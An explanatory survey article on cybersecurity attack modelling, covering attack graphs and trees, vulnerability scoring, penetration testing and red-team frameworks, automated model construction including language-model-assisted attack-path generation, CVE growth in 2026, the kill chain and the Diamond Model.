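# Attack modelling for automated red-teaming and vulnerability assessment

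## What an attack model is and what it is used for

An attack model is an explicit description of the steps an attacker could take against a computer system, their possible order, and the result. It can be a diagram on a whiteboard, a graph that a program computes from a network's configuration, or a set of rules that software uses to choose its next move. Organisations use attack models when they test their own defences. In these tests, the people who play the attacker are called the red team, and the staff who defend the network are called the blue team.

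Attack modelling has no agreed notation. *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax* (Lallie, Debattista and Bal, 2019) examined more than 180 published attack graphs and attack trees, the two most popular kinds of model in the academic literature. It found more than 75 ways of drawing the graphs and more than 20 of drawing the trees. Terminology varies too, with eleven names for the attacker alone, including "malefactor", "crook" and "bad guy". The review also sorts attack-modelling techniques more broadly into three families. Use-case methods take software designers' diagrams of how people use a system and adapt them to show misuse as well. Temporal methods show an attack as it unfolds over time. Graph-based methods, which include attack trees and attack graphs, draw an attack as points joined by lines.

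### The parts of an attack

Suppose a company runs a web server W, a file server F and a database D. An attacker on the internet wants the contents of D. The internet can reach only W, W can reach F and D, and F can reach D. Four attack steps are possible, labelled a to d.

| Step | From and to | What must hold before | What holds after | Chance of success | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
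| a | internet to W | W is reachable and has a weakness | attacker controls W | 0.6 | 2 |
| b | W to D | attacker controls W; D is reachable from W and has a weakness | attacker reads D | 0.3 | 3 |
| c | W to F | attacker controls W; F is reachable from W and has a weakness | attacker controls F | 0.5 | 2 |
| d | F to D | attacker controls F; D is reachable from F and has a weakness | attacker reads D | 0.8 | 2 |

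The chance of success is the probability that an attempt works when everything in the third column holds. The cost is in arbitrary units and could stand for hours of work or money. An attack path is a sequence of steps from the attacker's starting point to the goal, and this network has two, a-b and a-c-d. Path a-b is shorter, but its second step fails more than half the time. Path a-c-d needs three successes, and its last step is the most likely of the four to succeed. The better path for the attacker depends on what is measured and on what the attacker can do after a failed attempt.

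The standard terms describe the columns of this table. A vulnerability, in the definition that Lallie and colleagues use, is an exploitable weakness in the design, implementation or management of a system. An exploit is a set of steps, carried out in code or by hand, that uses one or more vulnerabilities to give the attacker a new capability. A precondition is a state that must hold for an exploit to work. Preconditions include the target's condition (such as the version of a service it runs), whether the attacker can reach the target, and the attacker's capability, meaning their existing tools, knowledge and access. Published models commonly show the services on the target but less often show reachability or capability. This is a serious omission because an attacker gains nothing from a vulnerable database that nobody can reach.

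A postcondition is a condition that holds after an exploit succeeds. Control of W is the postcondition of step a and a precondition of both b and c. These links connect separate steps into a path. The goal is the final postcondition, which here is reading D. Because nearly every postcondition is also a precondition of another step, many researchers use "precondition" for both and reserve "goal" for the final postcondition.

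Some preconditions hold before the attacker has done anything, and removing one of them can block every later step. If the company repairs the weakness in W, step a fails and the attacker cannot try b, c or d. If it repairs only the weakness behind b, the attacker can still follow the path a-c-d.

How preconditions combine matters as much as what they are. Step b needs both control of W and a reachable, vulnerable D, while reading D needs success at either b or d. Lallie and colleagues reproduce a published attack graph in which two conditions lead into one exploit, but the drawing does not show whether the exploit needs both or only one. It needs both, so a defender can block it by removing either. A reader who assumed that either was enough would wrongly conclude that removing just one would not block the exploit. Very few of the attack graphs in their survey show how preconditions combine.

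They also propose writing each step compactly as the vulnerability, the postcondition, the source machine and the target machine, in that order. Step b would read exploit(weakness in D, read access, W, D). The term "non-intrusive event" covers actions that help an attack without altering the target. Scanning a network to see which machines answer is a plausible example. The scan leaves the network unchanged, so a model that tracks only the state of the machines will miss what the attacker has learned.

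### Why a list of weaknesses is not enough

A vulnerability scanner identifies the operating system and applications on each machine and looks them up in a database of known flaws. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, describes scanning as a quick way to measure exposure to "surface vulnerabilities", weaknesses that exist independently of any others. But the guide warns that vulnerabilities rarely exist in isolation. Several low-risk ones can add up to a higher risk, so a scanner that rates each of them low may leave the assessor "falsely confident".

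In the example network, suppose the weakness behind step c is a shared folder on F with overly broad permissions, and the weakness behind step d is a backup account on F that D trusts without enough checks. A scanner might rate the folder as low risk. It might not report the backup account, because the problem is the trust between two machines rather than an outdated program. Yet an attacker who already controls W needs only these two weaknesses to read the database.

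Scanners can also overstate risk. In an example from NIST, a scanner rates a file-transfer server as a moderate risk because the server sends passwords unencrypted. If the organisation uses the server only for anonymous public downloads, no passwords cross the network and the real risk may be much lower. NIST also warns that scanners can have high false-positive rates and that their rating scales may not match one another.

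FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains a standard scale for individual flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. NIST's National Vulnerability Database treats version 4.0 scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 upwards as critical. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk, so a critical base score does not by itself show that a flaw should be fixed first. Users can add Threat metrics and Environmental metrics to the base score. If they add neither, the calculation uses default values and the result still looks complete, so the guide asks people to label a score CVSS-B when it rests on base metrics alone.

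A flaw's base score is the same wherever the flaw occurs. A database flaw gets the same score on D, two steps from the internet, as on a test machine with no network connection. An attack model adds information about where the flaw is and what an attacker could reach through it.

A threat model describes who might attack and why. *Review of Cybersecurity Assessment Methods* (Leszczyna, 2021) similarly distinguishes security assessment, which establishes how well a system is protected, from risk assessment, which establishes the threats and their possible consequences. For the company in the example, a threat model might name a criminal group that steals customer records for ransom. The attack model then lays out steps a, b, c and d. The two models depend on each other because the threat model sets the attacker's starting point, capability and goal. If the attacker were instead a disgruntled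 administrator who already controls F, they would need only step d to reach the database.

### Four kinds of security test

Organisations commission several kinds of test, and the names overlap in practice. NIST's glossary entry for *penetration testing* alone lists seven definitions. The kinds of test are easier to tell apart by what each has to deliver than by name.

A vulnerability assessment must deliver a ranked list of weaknesses, usually with advice on fixing them and usually without exploiting any. For the example network, it would report flaws on W, F and D. In some assessments, testers also explore the flaws to confirm that they exist and work out their consequences. Leszczyna calls this vulnerability analysis and distinguishes it from vulnerability identification, which automated tools largely handle.

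A penetration test is an authorised attempt to prove that weaknesses can be exploited by exploiting them. According to NIST's guide, in most tests the testers look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one. They gather information, attack and, if an attack succeeds, repeat the process from their new position. A tester who gained control of W would discover F and D only then. The final report describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and explains how to reduce it. Exploits can break systems, and skilled testers are expensive, so the guide suggests that one penetration test a year may be sufficient, with regular scans in between. Under NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, all parties agree on rules of engagement beforehand.

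The same catalogue describes red-team exercises as an extension of penetration testing that also examines whether the organisation can defend itself. A red-team exercise therefore has to report both what the attackers achieved and what the defenders noticed. Under *TIBER-EU*, the European Central Bank (ECB) framework for testing financial institutions, the defenders, or blue team, get no advance warning, and the outcome is not a pass or a fail. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on the red team's report requires the root causes of successful attacks, remedies in order of priority, and a short account in lay terms for senior management. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on the blue team's report requires a list of which actions the defenders detected at each step the red team took. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on the summary that follows requires a record of the attack paths the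 red team executed and the "flags", or agreed targets, it captured.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, applicable since 17 January 2025, provides for tests of this kind at financial entities that authorities identify (ECB, 2025). Its term for them is "threat-led penetration testing", which is another reason not to rely on a test's name to tell what kind of test it is.

Adversary emulation reproduces the known behaviour of a particular kind of attacker to show whether the defences detect or block it at each stage. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with red teaming, where the team tries to reach its objective undetected and show the damage a breach would do. Suppose intelligence reports show that a criminal group usually moves through file servers. A team emulating that group would take a-c-d even if it had found b easy, to learn whether the blue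 team sees that movement. A red team choosing its own route would take whichever path looked quieter.

Strom and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit, define red teaming as proceeding without known threat intelligence, which makes it separate from adversary emulation. Tests under the European framework, by contrast, begin with a report on the threats an institution faces. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on threat intelligence, the red team uses that report as the starting point for its scenarios. In this broader and more convenient usage, adversary emulation is one kind of red-team exercise.

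### Three uses of a model

An attack model can help in any of these tests, but what it has to contain depends on the job.

An attack model is often used to describe an attack to people. A manager who would not read a forty-page scan report can follow a drawing of the route from the internet to W, then to F and D. The drawing needs no probabilities, and a little vagueness does limited harm if somebody can explain it. Lallie and colleagues list many claimed benefits of such diagrams, including quicker understanding by non-experts and easier discussion. These benefits are plausible, but they also report that little empirical or comparative research has tested how effective the diagrams are.

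An attack model needs more detail when a program will compute with it. For the program to work out which attacks are possible, how likely they are or which repair would block the most of them, the model must include every precondition and whether AND or OR connects them. Ranking paths also requires numbers like those in the table, and the ranking can be no more reliable than those numbers. A person could do this work by hand for the example network, but with thousands of machines, just listing every path becomes a serious computing problem.

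An attack model can also guide a tool that carries out attacks. Enoch, Huang and colleagues (2020) built *HARMer* to do this because manual red-team exercises depend on the team members' skill and available time. They object that attack graphs list possible paths without indicating which one an attacker would follow, information a program needs to choose its attack. HARMer works in four phases. It collects data about the network, builds a model from it, plans an attack, and executes the plan with existing attack tools. When it cannot execute a path, it eliminates that path and updates the plan before trying again. They ran it on an enterprise network and on Amazon's cloud service.

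For a tool of this sort, the model must match each step to an action the software can perform and include a rule for what to do when a step fails. Suppose the tool controls W and its attempt at b fails. It could retry b, switch to c, or stop because another attempt might alert the blue team. A diagram can leave that decision to the reader, and a list of paths does not specify which option to take.

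The main classes of attack model suit these jobs to different degrees. Stage models and ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of observed attacker tactics and techniques, describe what attackers do and roughly in what order. Attack trees break one goal into sub-goals with AND and OR. Attack graphs, which programs often generate from system data, show how steps or system states lead to one another across a whole network. Planning models choose the attacker's next action when outcomes are uncertain and, in some versions, when the attacker cannot see the full state of the network. Learning attackers, such as programs trained in simulators and agents built on language models, choose actions without a complete plan written in advance. Attack models for AI systems cover weaknesses in what an AI model has learned as well as in ordinary software.

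## How attack models are built from system and vulnerability data

The example network came with a completed table of attack steps. For a real company, someone has to build that table from scans, configuration files, public databases and what the system administrators remember.

### The inputs and their gaps

An attack model needs five kinds of input.

| Input | Example | Usual source |
| --- | --- | --- |
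| Hosts and services | F runs a file-sharing service | network scan or inventory |
| Reachability | W can connect to F, but the internet cannot | firewall and router rules |
| Accounts and trust | D accepts logins from a backup account on F | machine settings, administrators |
| Known vulnerabilities | W's web software has a published flaw | scanner results matched to public records |
| Attacker capability | the attacker starts on the internet with no password | threat model |

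A network scanner such as Nmap sends traffic to each address and uses the replies to identify which services are running and, often, their versions. The results depend on where the scanner is; from the internet, it would find only W. Firewall rules help to fill in what the scan misses. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) describes a system by Ingols, Lippmann and Piwowarski that imports vulnerability scanner results, data from two makes of firewall and records from public databases, then computes a matrix of which network resources can reach which others.

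Account and trust settings, such as those for F's backup account, are harder to collect, and a vulnerability scanner may miss them. Collecting them is also risky because an attacker could use them too. Konsta and colleagues warn that the configuration data a generator needs can itself be a vulnerability.

Most publicly known flaws have a record in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a list that gives each one an identifier and a short description. The maker of the affected product or a security research organisation typically issues the record, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from these records. To turn a record into an attack step, a modeller needs to know which versions have the flaw, what access the attacker must already have, and what the attacker gains by exploiting it.

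NIST no longer tries to add details such as severity scores to every record in its National Vulnerability Database. Since 15 April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported, it has automatically added them only for flaws that are on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, or that affect software that the federal government uses or that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). For other flaws, a modeller depends on what the record's issuer wrote or on a commercial database.

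Issuers and NIST sometimes disagree about details that an attack model needs. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck* (2026) compares NIST's ratings with those of VulnCheck, a security firm that issues CVE records and tracks attacks. For one flaw, VulnCheck rated the privileges an attacker needs as none, while NIST's analysts rated them as low, reasoning that someone attacking from the machine itself typically already has some privileges. The choice may change a severity score only slightly, but it adds or removes a precondition in an attack model, which can determine whether an attack path exists.

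Severity scores also don't show whether anybody is exploiting a flaw. FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Other organisations list flaws that attackers have already used, but their lists differ a great deal. VulnCheck runs canaries, which are real vulnerable machines put online to attract attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers tried 61 of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 on these canaries, and that CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

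Some tools also treat public exploit code as a sign that a step is likely to succeed, but this sign has become less reliable. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for high-profile flaws. His team at VulnCheck rejects GitHub repositories most often because they contain no exploit code. A tool that merely counts repositories would raise its estimated chance of success even when those repositories contain no exploit.

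The modeller has to choose the attacker's capability because scans don't measure it. This choice deserves as much scrutiny as the technical data, since every attack path starts from it.

A scanner that matches software versions against a database cannot find flaws missing from that database. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and for 23.43% of them, Garrity found evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE record appeared. The problem is worse for ransomware, which locks a victim's data until they pay. According to VulnCheck (2026), 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were first discovered because attackers were already using them. These scanners may also miss flaws in code a company wrote for itself, since there may be no public record of them. Static analysers, which search source code for risky patterns, can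 find some of these flaws.

### Three ways to build a model

Konsta and colleagues surveyed programs that generate attack trees and attack graphs automatically from inputs like these, and sorted them into three construction routes.

A **model-driven** program translates a description of the system into an attack model by fixed rules. Ivanova, Probst and colleagues did this for descriptions that cover people and places as well as computers. Their method works as follows:

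1. The user supplies a graph of locations, assets and people, including how they connect and who may have access to what.
2. The rules work out, for each asset, which sets of actions would give an attacker access to it.
3. One asset often depends on another. To enter a server room, for example, the attacker may first need a key. The program attaches the ways of getting the key beneath the step that needs it.
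4. The result is a single attack tree for the asset that the user wants to protect.

The weakness of model-driven methods is that somebody must do much of the work beforehand. All those in the survey start from an existing threat model, although producing a first threat model is one of the main reasons to automate. The clearest case is a method by Schiele and Gadyatskaya that converts a finished attack tree into an attack graph, so it only helps somebody who already has a tree.

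An **analysis-driven** program searches the description for ways to break a stated security requirement. Pinchinat, Acher and Vojtisek built one such tool, ATSyRA, for military buildings. The user describes the building, the attacker's capabilities and the asset at risk. A model checker, a program that systematically explores the states a system can reach, then finds the sequences of actions by which the attacker can get the asset. These sequences form an attack graph. A security expert then defines higher-level actions and how each breaks down into smaller ones, and ATSyRA uses these definitions to turn the graph into an attack tree.

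The difficulty here is the amount of computation. Three yes-or-no facts about the example network (whether the attacker controls W, controls F and can read D) allow eight combinations. Each further fact doubles the number, so forty facts allow more than a trillion. Konsta and colleagues warn that this "state-space explosion" may rule out model checking for real systems. Some other analysis-driven programs avoid listing every combination by computing only what the attacker can reach, as Ingols and colleagues do, or by applying logical rules, as the attack-graph generator MulVAL does.

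A **vulnerability-driven** program starts from patterns of known attacks and tries to fit them to the system. Phillips and Swiler published an early example in 1998. They stored common attack steps as templates, along with attacker profiles, and their procedure works backwards from the target. In the example network, it would start from D, look for templates that end with the attacker reading it, and find steps b and d. Step d requires control of F, so the procedure would next look for a way to gain F and find step c. Steps b and c both require control of W, so it would then find step a, which starts from the internet, where the attacker already is.

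A program can build an attack model from traces of past attacks instead of templates. Pinchinat, Schwarzentruber and Lê Cong wrote a grammar that defines valid attacks and used it to parse event logs into attack trees.

Template libraries go out of date unless somebody keeps adding to them, and a library with too few templates will produce an incomplete model. Because templates are meant to suit every system, they can also be too general for any particular one. Logs are more specific, but the modeller may not have access to them, and they contain only attacks that somebody has already tried.

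Programs often combine these approaches. For example, the system by Ingols and colleagues uses public vulnerability records and also analyses which machines can reach one another.

Konsta and colleagues report a pool of 20 papers, but their summary table lists 22. They found the first few by searching titles and the rest by following citations, so they may have missed work that uses other terms. Nine of the 22 papers report experiments. None has a reproducibility badge, which some journals and conferences give when reviewers have checked a paper's code or data. The oldest papers appeared before such badges existed, so the lack of one is weak evidence against them, but it leaves prospective users with little assurance that a method will work outside its original test. The table lists an available tool for only four papers, and only two of those tools are open-source. Eleven papers give formal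 proofs, which can show that a program correctly derives a model from its inputs, but not that the inputs match the real network.

The survey also finds that, with every route, a program can generate a model that means nothing to the people who need it. Most methods that address this problem have a person guide or correct the result. Konsta and colleagues recommend balancing automation with expert input, because asking experts for too much is tedious and asking for too little may make the output meaningless.

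### Language models that write the formal model

Much of the information an attack model needs exists only as ordinary text, such as the description in a CVE record. In 2019, Bezawada, Ray and Tiwary tried to turn these descriptions into formal attack steps using older language-processing techniques. They tested their system only on a limited case study, and hand-written extraction rules handle varied wording and unstated details poorly. Two papers from 2026 instead use large language models to write parts of the formal model.

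In *CVE2AP*, Cui, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) gave language models the text of one CVE record at a time and asked them to write an attack path in PDDL, a standard planning language in which every action has explicit preconditions and effects. For the weakness in W, a path might begin with W exposed and running the vulnerable version, continue with the attacker preparing and sending malicious input, and end with a single impact, such as the attacker gaining higher privileges.

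CVE descriptions often leave out some of these steps, so the prompt instructs the language model to fill gaps with cautious assumptions based on common security knowledge. It also instructs the model to assume that the attacker has no inside knowledge of the system, cannot break strong cryptography, and starts with no passwords or network access beyond what the CVE record implies.

The test set consisted of 21 CVE records, each with a reference path written by experts. Cui and colleagues tried six language models with 12 versions of the prompt, for a total of 252 outputs per model. The table shows average results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best performer, and Qwen3-32B, the best of four Qwen3 models they ran on their own hardware.

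| What they checked | How they checked it | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid PDDL | automatic syntax check | 86.9% | 39.7% |
| A plan exists from start to goal | planning program | 78.6% | about a third |
| Similar in meaning to the record and the expert's path | numerical text comparison | 53.8% | over 20% |
| Faithful account of the attack | another language model as judge | 93.1% | over 20% |

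The 93.1% figure needs some caution because a language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the paths instead of human experts. The figure is also higher than the share of outputs for which the planner could find a plan, so the judge must have accepted some paths that do not work as formal models. The test set is also small. The 252 outputs come from repeated runs on the same 21 vulnerabilities, so they reveal little about how the method would handle other kinds of flaw.

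Typical errors were formal, such as an action that used an undeclared variable. To catch these, Cui and colleagues ran the planner Metric-FF on each output and sent its error messages back to the language model, which had up to three attempts to correct them. This raised the share of valid PDDL by up to 49 percentage points and the share with a workable plan by up to 41, depending on the model. The judge's acceptance rate rose by at most 12 points, and the text-similarity score fell slightly.

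This pattern makes sense because the planner can identify a missing declaration but cannot detect a false claim about how the vulnerability works. If the language model invents an easy way to gain administrator rights and writes it in valid PDDL, the planner will accept it. Cui and colleagues left feedback on meaning to future work because existing checks give a verdict or a score without locating the mistake.

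CVE2AP also handles only one vulnerability per path. It could describe step a or step b, but it does not join them. Its input omits which machines a company has and how they connect.

Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, worked from scans of a particular target to supply attack graphs to software agents that carry out penetration tests. They combined a language model with MulVAL, which derives attack paths from facts about a system and rules about attacks. They call this combination neuro-symbolic because it pairs a neural network with a program that follows explicit logic.

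The facts come from three scanners: Nmap for network services, Trivy for known flaws and configuration, and Semgrep for risky patterns in source code. Ordinary software translates their findings into MulVAL's format. The language models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o helped write the rules in advance. One layer of rules describes general techniques from ATT&CK, and another covers specific web weaknesses. Further rules link the two layers, so a finding such as "this page accepts user input and uses a database" can count towards a broader technique. MulVAL computes the paths without a language model, so a reader can trace every step back to a rule and a fact.

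Stevanovic and Wachter tested the system on 54 web-security puzzles from the CyBench collection. Each puzzle has one or more intended vulnerabilities, which were identified from its source code and published solutions. For every puzzle, the system produced a graph that reached an attack goal. In 28 cases the paths included every intended vulnerability, in two they included some, and in 24 they included none.

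For each of those 24 puzzles, the system found a complete route to compromise that did not use the weakness the puzzle was built around. On average, 83.9% of the paths for each puzzle involved none of the intended vulnerabilities. Stevanovic and Wachter call these "noise paths", but note that some could be real alternative attacks, because the answer key lists only the intended ones. Nobody tried to carry out the paths, so the experiment cannot show how many are real.

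The whole process was quick, taking a median of 24.9 seconds, of which MulVAL's reasoning took 2.7. The errors may have come from a scanner missing evidence, the translation software dropping or mislabelling it, or the rules lacking the relevant attack or allowing steps that were logically possible but irrelevant. The researchers did not trace errors to particular components. They inspected the web-related rules by hand and checked for duplicates among the terms the rules use, but they had no automatic way to validate a rule's meaning. They conclude that the graphs are not yet reliable enough to guide an agent unchecked, and they did not test whether an agent would perform better with them.

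Language models can save much of the work of writing formal models, but someone still has to check that the steps match reality. A missing rule is especially easy to overlook because the resulting graph doesn't show the attack.

### How a model goes out of date

An attack model describes a system as it was when somebody collected the data. If an administrator opens a firewall port between the internet and F, the example network gains a path that the old model does not show. Konsta and colleagues knew of only one method, Phillips and Swiler's, for handling such changes more dynamically.

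A model can also become wrong while the network stays the same, because somebody discovers a flaw in software the company already runs. This happened far more often in 2026. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 109,348 new CVE records between January and 5 December, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. The average rose from about 138 a day in January to 574 a day in November. Other counts differ a little. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives VulnCheck's total as 100,222 on 13 November, while another tracker had 97,664 the next morning.

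According to KIberblick, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Changes in reporting also contribute. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to issuers clearing old backlogs and to growth in the amount of software. Some issuers also register far more CVEs than others. The Linux project, for example, began assigning CVE identifiers to thousands of bug fixes in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The number of records has therefore risen more than the danger has, but a modeller may still have to check each new record.

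Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. Garrity calculated that the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of the number of new CVE records, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI, using 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%. Selecting flaws by severity leaves far more than attackers exploit. Epoch AI's data include 3,614 critical flaws from the first half of 2026, over seven times the 495 flaws of any severity that VulnCheck added to its exploited list in that period.

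The 1.4% figure compares two different groups, because many of the 495 flaws had CVE records from earlier years. It therefore doesn't give the chance that attackers will use a new flaw. The website Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, partly because the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue records, which raises the number of records even if attackers do nothing different. Tracking the records from a single year gives a clearer answer. CyberScoop reported from VulnCheck's data that by early 2026 attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%. That number will grow as attackers exploit more of those flaws. Dividing all 884 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in 2025 by Epoch AI's total for the year would instead give about 1.8%.

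The number of attacks can also grow while the percentage stays steady. VulnCheck still put the share at about 1.4% in November, when the year's total had already doubled, so the number of exploited flaws would have doubled too. Garrity's figures for the first half of the year showed slower growth, with 10% more exploited flaws than in the previous six months and 45% more CVE records. But *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found an increase of almost 100% in exploitations. The two organisations may be counting different things, so it is hard to say how quickly the real threat is growing.

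By one measure, the time available to update a model has shrunk. For newly exploited flaws, the median delay between the CVE record and VulnCheck's listing fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number exploited within 31 days of publication was about 200, similar to earlier periods.

Including only flaws that attackers are known to use would keep the model small, but it would leave out most of the minor weaknesses that attackers can combine, which are a main reason to build an attack model. Including every flaw could add many paths that no attacker will try, because hundreds of new records appear each day. One compromise is to keep the full set of flaws and update the most urgent first. CISA's guidance for US government agencies recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, how easily an attack can be automated, its technical impact and whether the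 system is exposed to the public. An attack model can help assess public exposure because it already records what an attacker on the internet can reach.

However, lists of exploited flaws can lag far behind attacks. On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck published a batch of CVE records for OpenEMR, a free program that medical practices use to keep patient records. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the firm put vulnerable copies online as canaries and that the first attacks arrived the next day. Over 23 days, the firm recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws, six of them new. By 4 December, none of the eight was on CISA's list, so a clinic that limited its attack model to that list would still have seen no path through its patient-records server.

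## Models of attack stages and attacker behaviour

The programs described so far start from a defender's network and work out what an attacker could do to it. Other models start from attackers' behaviour in past intrusions. Analysts note what the intruders did and in what order, and look for patterns likely to recur. A red team can use such a model to imitate a real group before anyone has finished an inventory of the network, but the model cannot show whether the group's methods would work there.

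### The kill chain

The best-known stage model came from analysts at Lockheed Martin, a US defence company. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting, in which a failure at any stage interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divide an intrusion into seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
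2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-access program into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends the package by email, website, USB stick or other means.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, usually through a software flaw but sometimes because a user fell for a trick.
5. Installation: the attacker installs a backdoor to keep access.
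6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can then operate the machine by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals data, does other damage or moves on to further machines.

The kill chain divides a single intrusion into phases that occur in a fixed order. Hutchins and colleagues argue that "just one mitigation breaks the chain", because the attacker has to succeed at every phase. They list possible defences for each phase. For example, monitoring software can detect exploitation, a patch can prevent it and memory protection can interrupt it.

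Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, describes earlier network defence as mostly patching flaws and searching for the signatures of malicious code, with little attention to who was attacking or why. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to use attackers' habits against them, because someone who attacks the same company repeatedly tends to reuse tools, addresses or methods, which defenders can then recognise.

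Their evidence is three attempts to break into Lockheed Martin in March 2009. On 3 March, the company's analysts found an email carrying a PDF file that exploited a known flaw with no patch yet. They reconstructed the attack phase by phase and recorded identifying details. An email the next day reused many of these details, so the defenders could block it. The third attempt, on 23 March, had a new sender, a new subject and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker. But it carried the same backdoor as the earlier attempts and came through the same internet address as the second, and the defenders caught it too.

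The case shows how defenders can stop an attack on an unknown flaw if the attacker changes only part of the operation, but it is one company's account of its own success. None of the three attempts reached the seventh phase, so the case provides little evidence of how useful the model is once an attacker has broken in.

In the example network, the first six phases of the kill chain cover only the takeover of W on path a-c-d. Steps c and d, the moves to the file server and then to the database, both fall under actions on objectives. The kill chain also leaves out alternative routes, such as a-b.

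### The argument over order and the perimeter

Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that six of the kill chain's seven phases concern getting in, which may take little time, while the last can take months and thousands of small steps. He also argued that the phases assume malware. An intruder who logs in with remote-access credentials may not need an exploit or install anything, and an insider is already within the network. He considered the first three phases of little practical use because defenders can't directly influence them. He recommended concentrating on the seventh phase and buying software that detects unusual behaviour inside the network. His company, LightCyber, worked in that field, so he had a commercial reason to favour this remedy.

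Mason (2014) replied two weeks later in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome*. He conceded that the two usual complaints, that the model focuses on outside attackers and that its seventh phase is too broad, were "technically correct", but thought users could adapt it. An insider still looks around, exploits weak controls and pursues a goal, and some teams he knew had divided the seventh phase into smaller steps. Mason, who ran incident response for a security firm, also valued the kill chain for finding gaps in detection. A team can list which of its tools detect anything in each phase and may discover that it would notice nothing before the attacker starts stealing data.

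The 2009 case counters part of Engel's criticism. Defenders cannot stop attackers from preparing a malicious file, but they can examine the file after it arrives. Lockheed Martin's analysts used details from the early phases to recognise later attempts. Engel's criticism about what happens after the break-in is stronger. Mason's remedy works within one team, but if every team subdivides the last phase differently, the teams lose the common vocabulary that made the model useful.

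*Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Pols's 2017 master's thesis about a hacking group linked to Russia, proposed the Unified Kill Chain, which merges the original kill chain with ATT&CK. Its 18 phases cover activity both outside and inside the defended network, and they include lateral movement, the move from one machine to another, as a separate phase. The model still has to be applied with some flexibility, since attackers skip some phases and repeat others each time they reach a new machine.

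### The Diamond Model

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) uses a single event as its unit of analysis. In each event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. These four features, which form the corners of the diamond, show who attacked whom and with what, information that a phase name does not give. Analysts can also record the event's time, phase, result, direction, general method and the resources it needed.

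Each feature also has a confidence value, because analysts often have to guess. In simplified form, an event is the list

E = ⟨(adversary, c₁), (capability, c₂), (infrastructure, c₃), (victim, c₄), …⟩

where c₁ to c₄ are the confidence values. For step c of the example, the adversary is the criminal group, the capability is a way of abusing the shared folder, the infrastructure is W and the victim is F. In step a, W was the victim. The attacker has turned a captured machine into equipment for the next attack, a change that a list of phases would miss.

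Analysts use the links between the corners of the Diamond Model to find what they don't know. Caltagirone and colleagues call this pivoting. For example, if analysts know the address an attack came from, they can look for further victims among the other machines that have contacted it.

Analysts describe a whole attack by joining events into an activity thread. An arrow from event x to event y means that x came directly before y and that the adversary carried out y because of x. The arrow's label records the analyst's confidence in the link, whether y required x or could have been reached another way, whether the link is observed or hypothetical, and what x provided. The arrow from a to c would be marked as required and as providing control of W. The thread therefore records preconditions and postconditions, but only for actions that somebody took or may have taken.

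Threads follow an ordered list of phases that the analyst chooses, but arrows can return to an earlier phase or cross to another victim. Caltagirone and colleagues think the number of competing lists suggests that no single list fits every attack.

In their worked example, an attacker who has taken over a network administrator's computer at one company sends a convincing email to the chief research officer of another. None of the observed events explains how the attacker knew the officer's address and role. The analyst adds a hypothetical event, marked as unproven, in which the attacker read the administrator's contact list. The analyst then checks the computer's logs for evidence.

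Analysts sometimes underuse the confidence values. AL-Mohannadi, Mirza and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber-attack modeling analysis techniques*, applied the model to a case in which an employee opened a malicious email attachment. They found two internet addresses and inferred from them that the attacker had well-structured infrastructure. Two addresses are weak evidence for that, and they could have warned readers by giving the inference a low confidence value.

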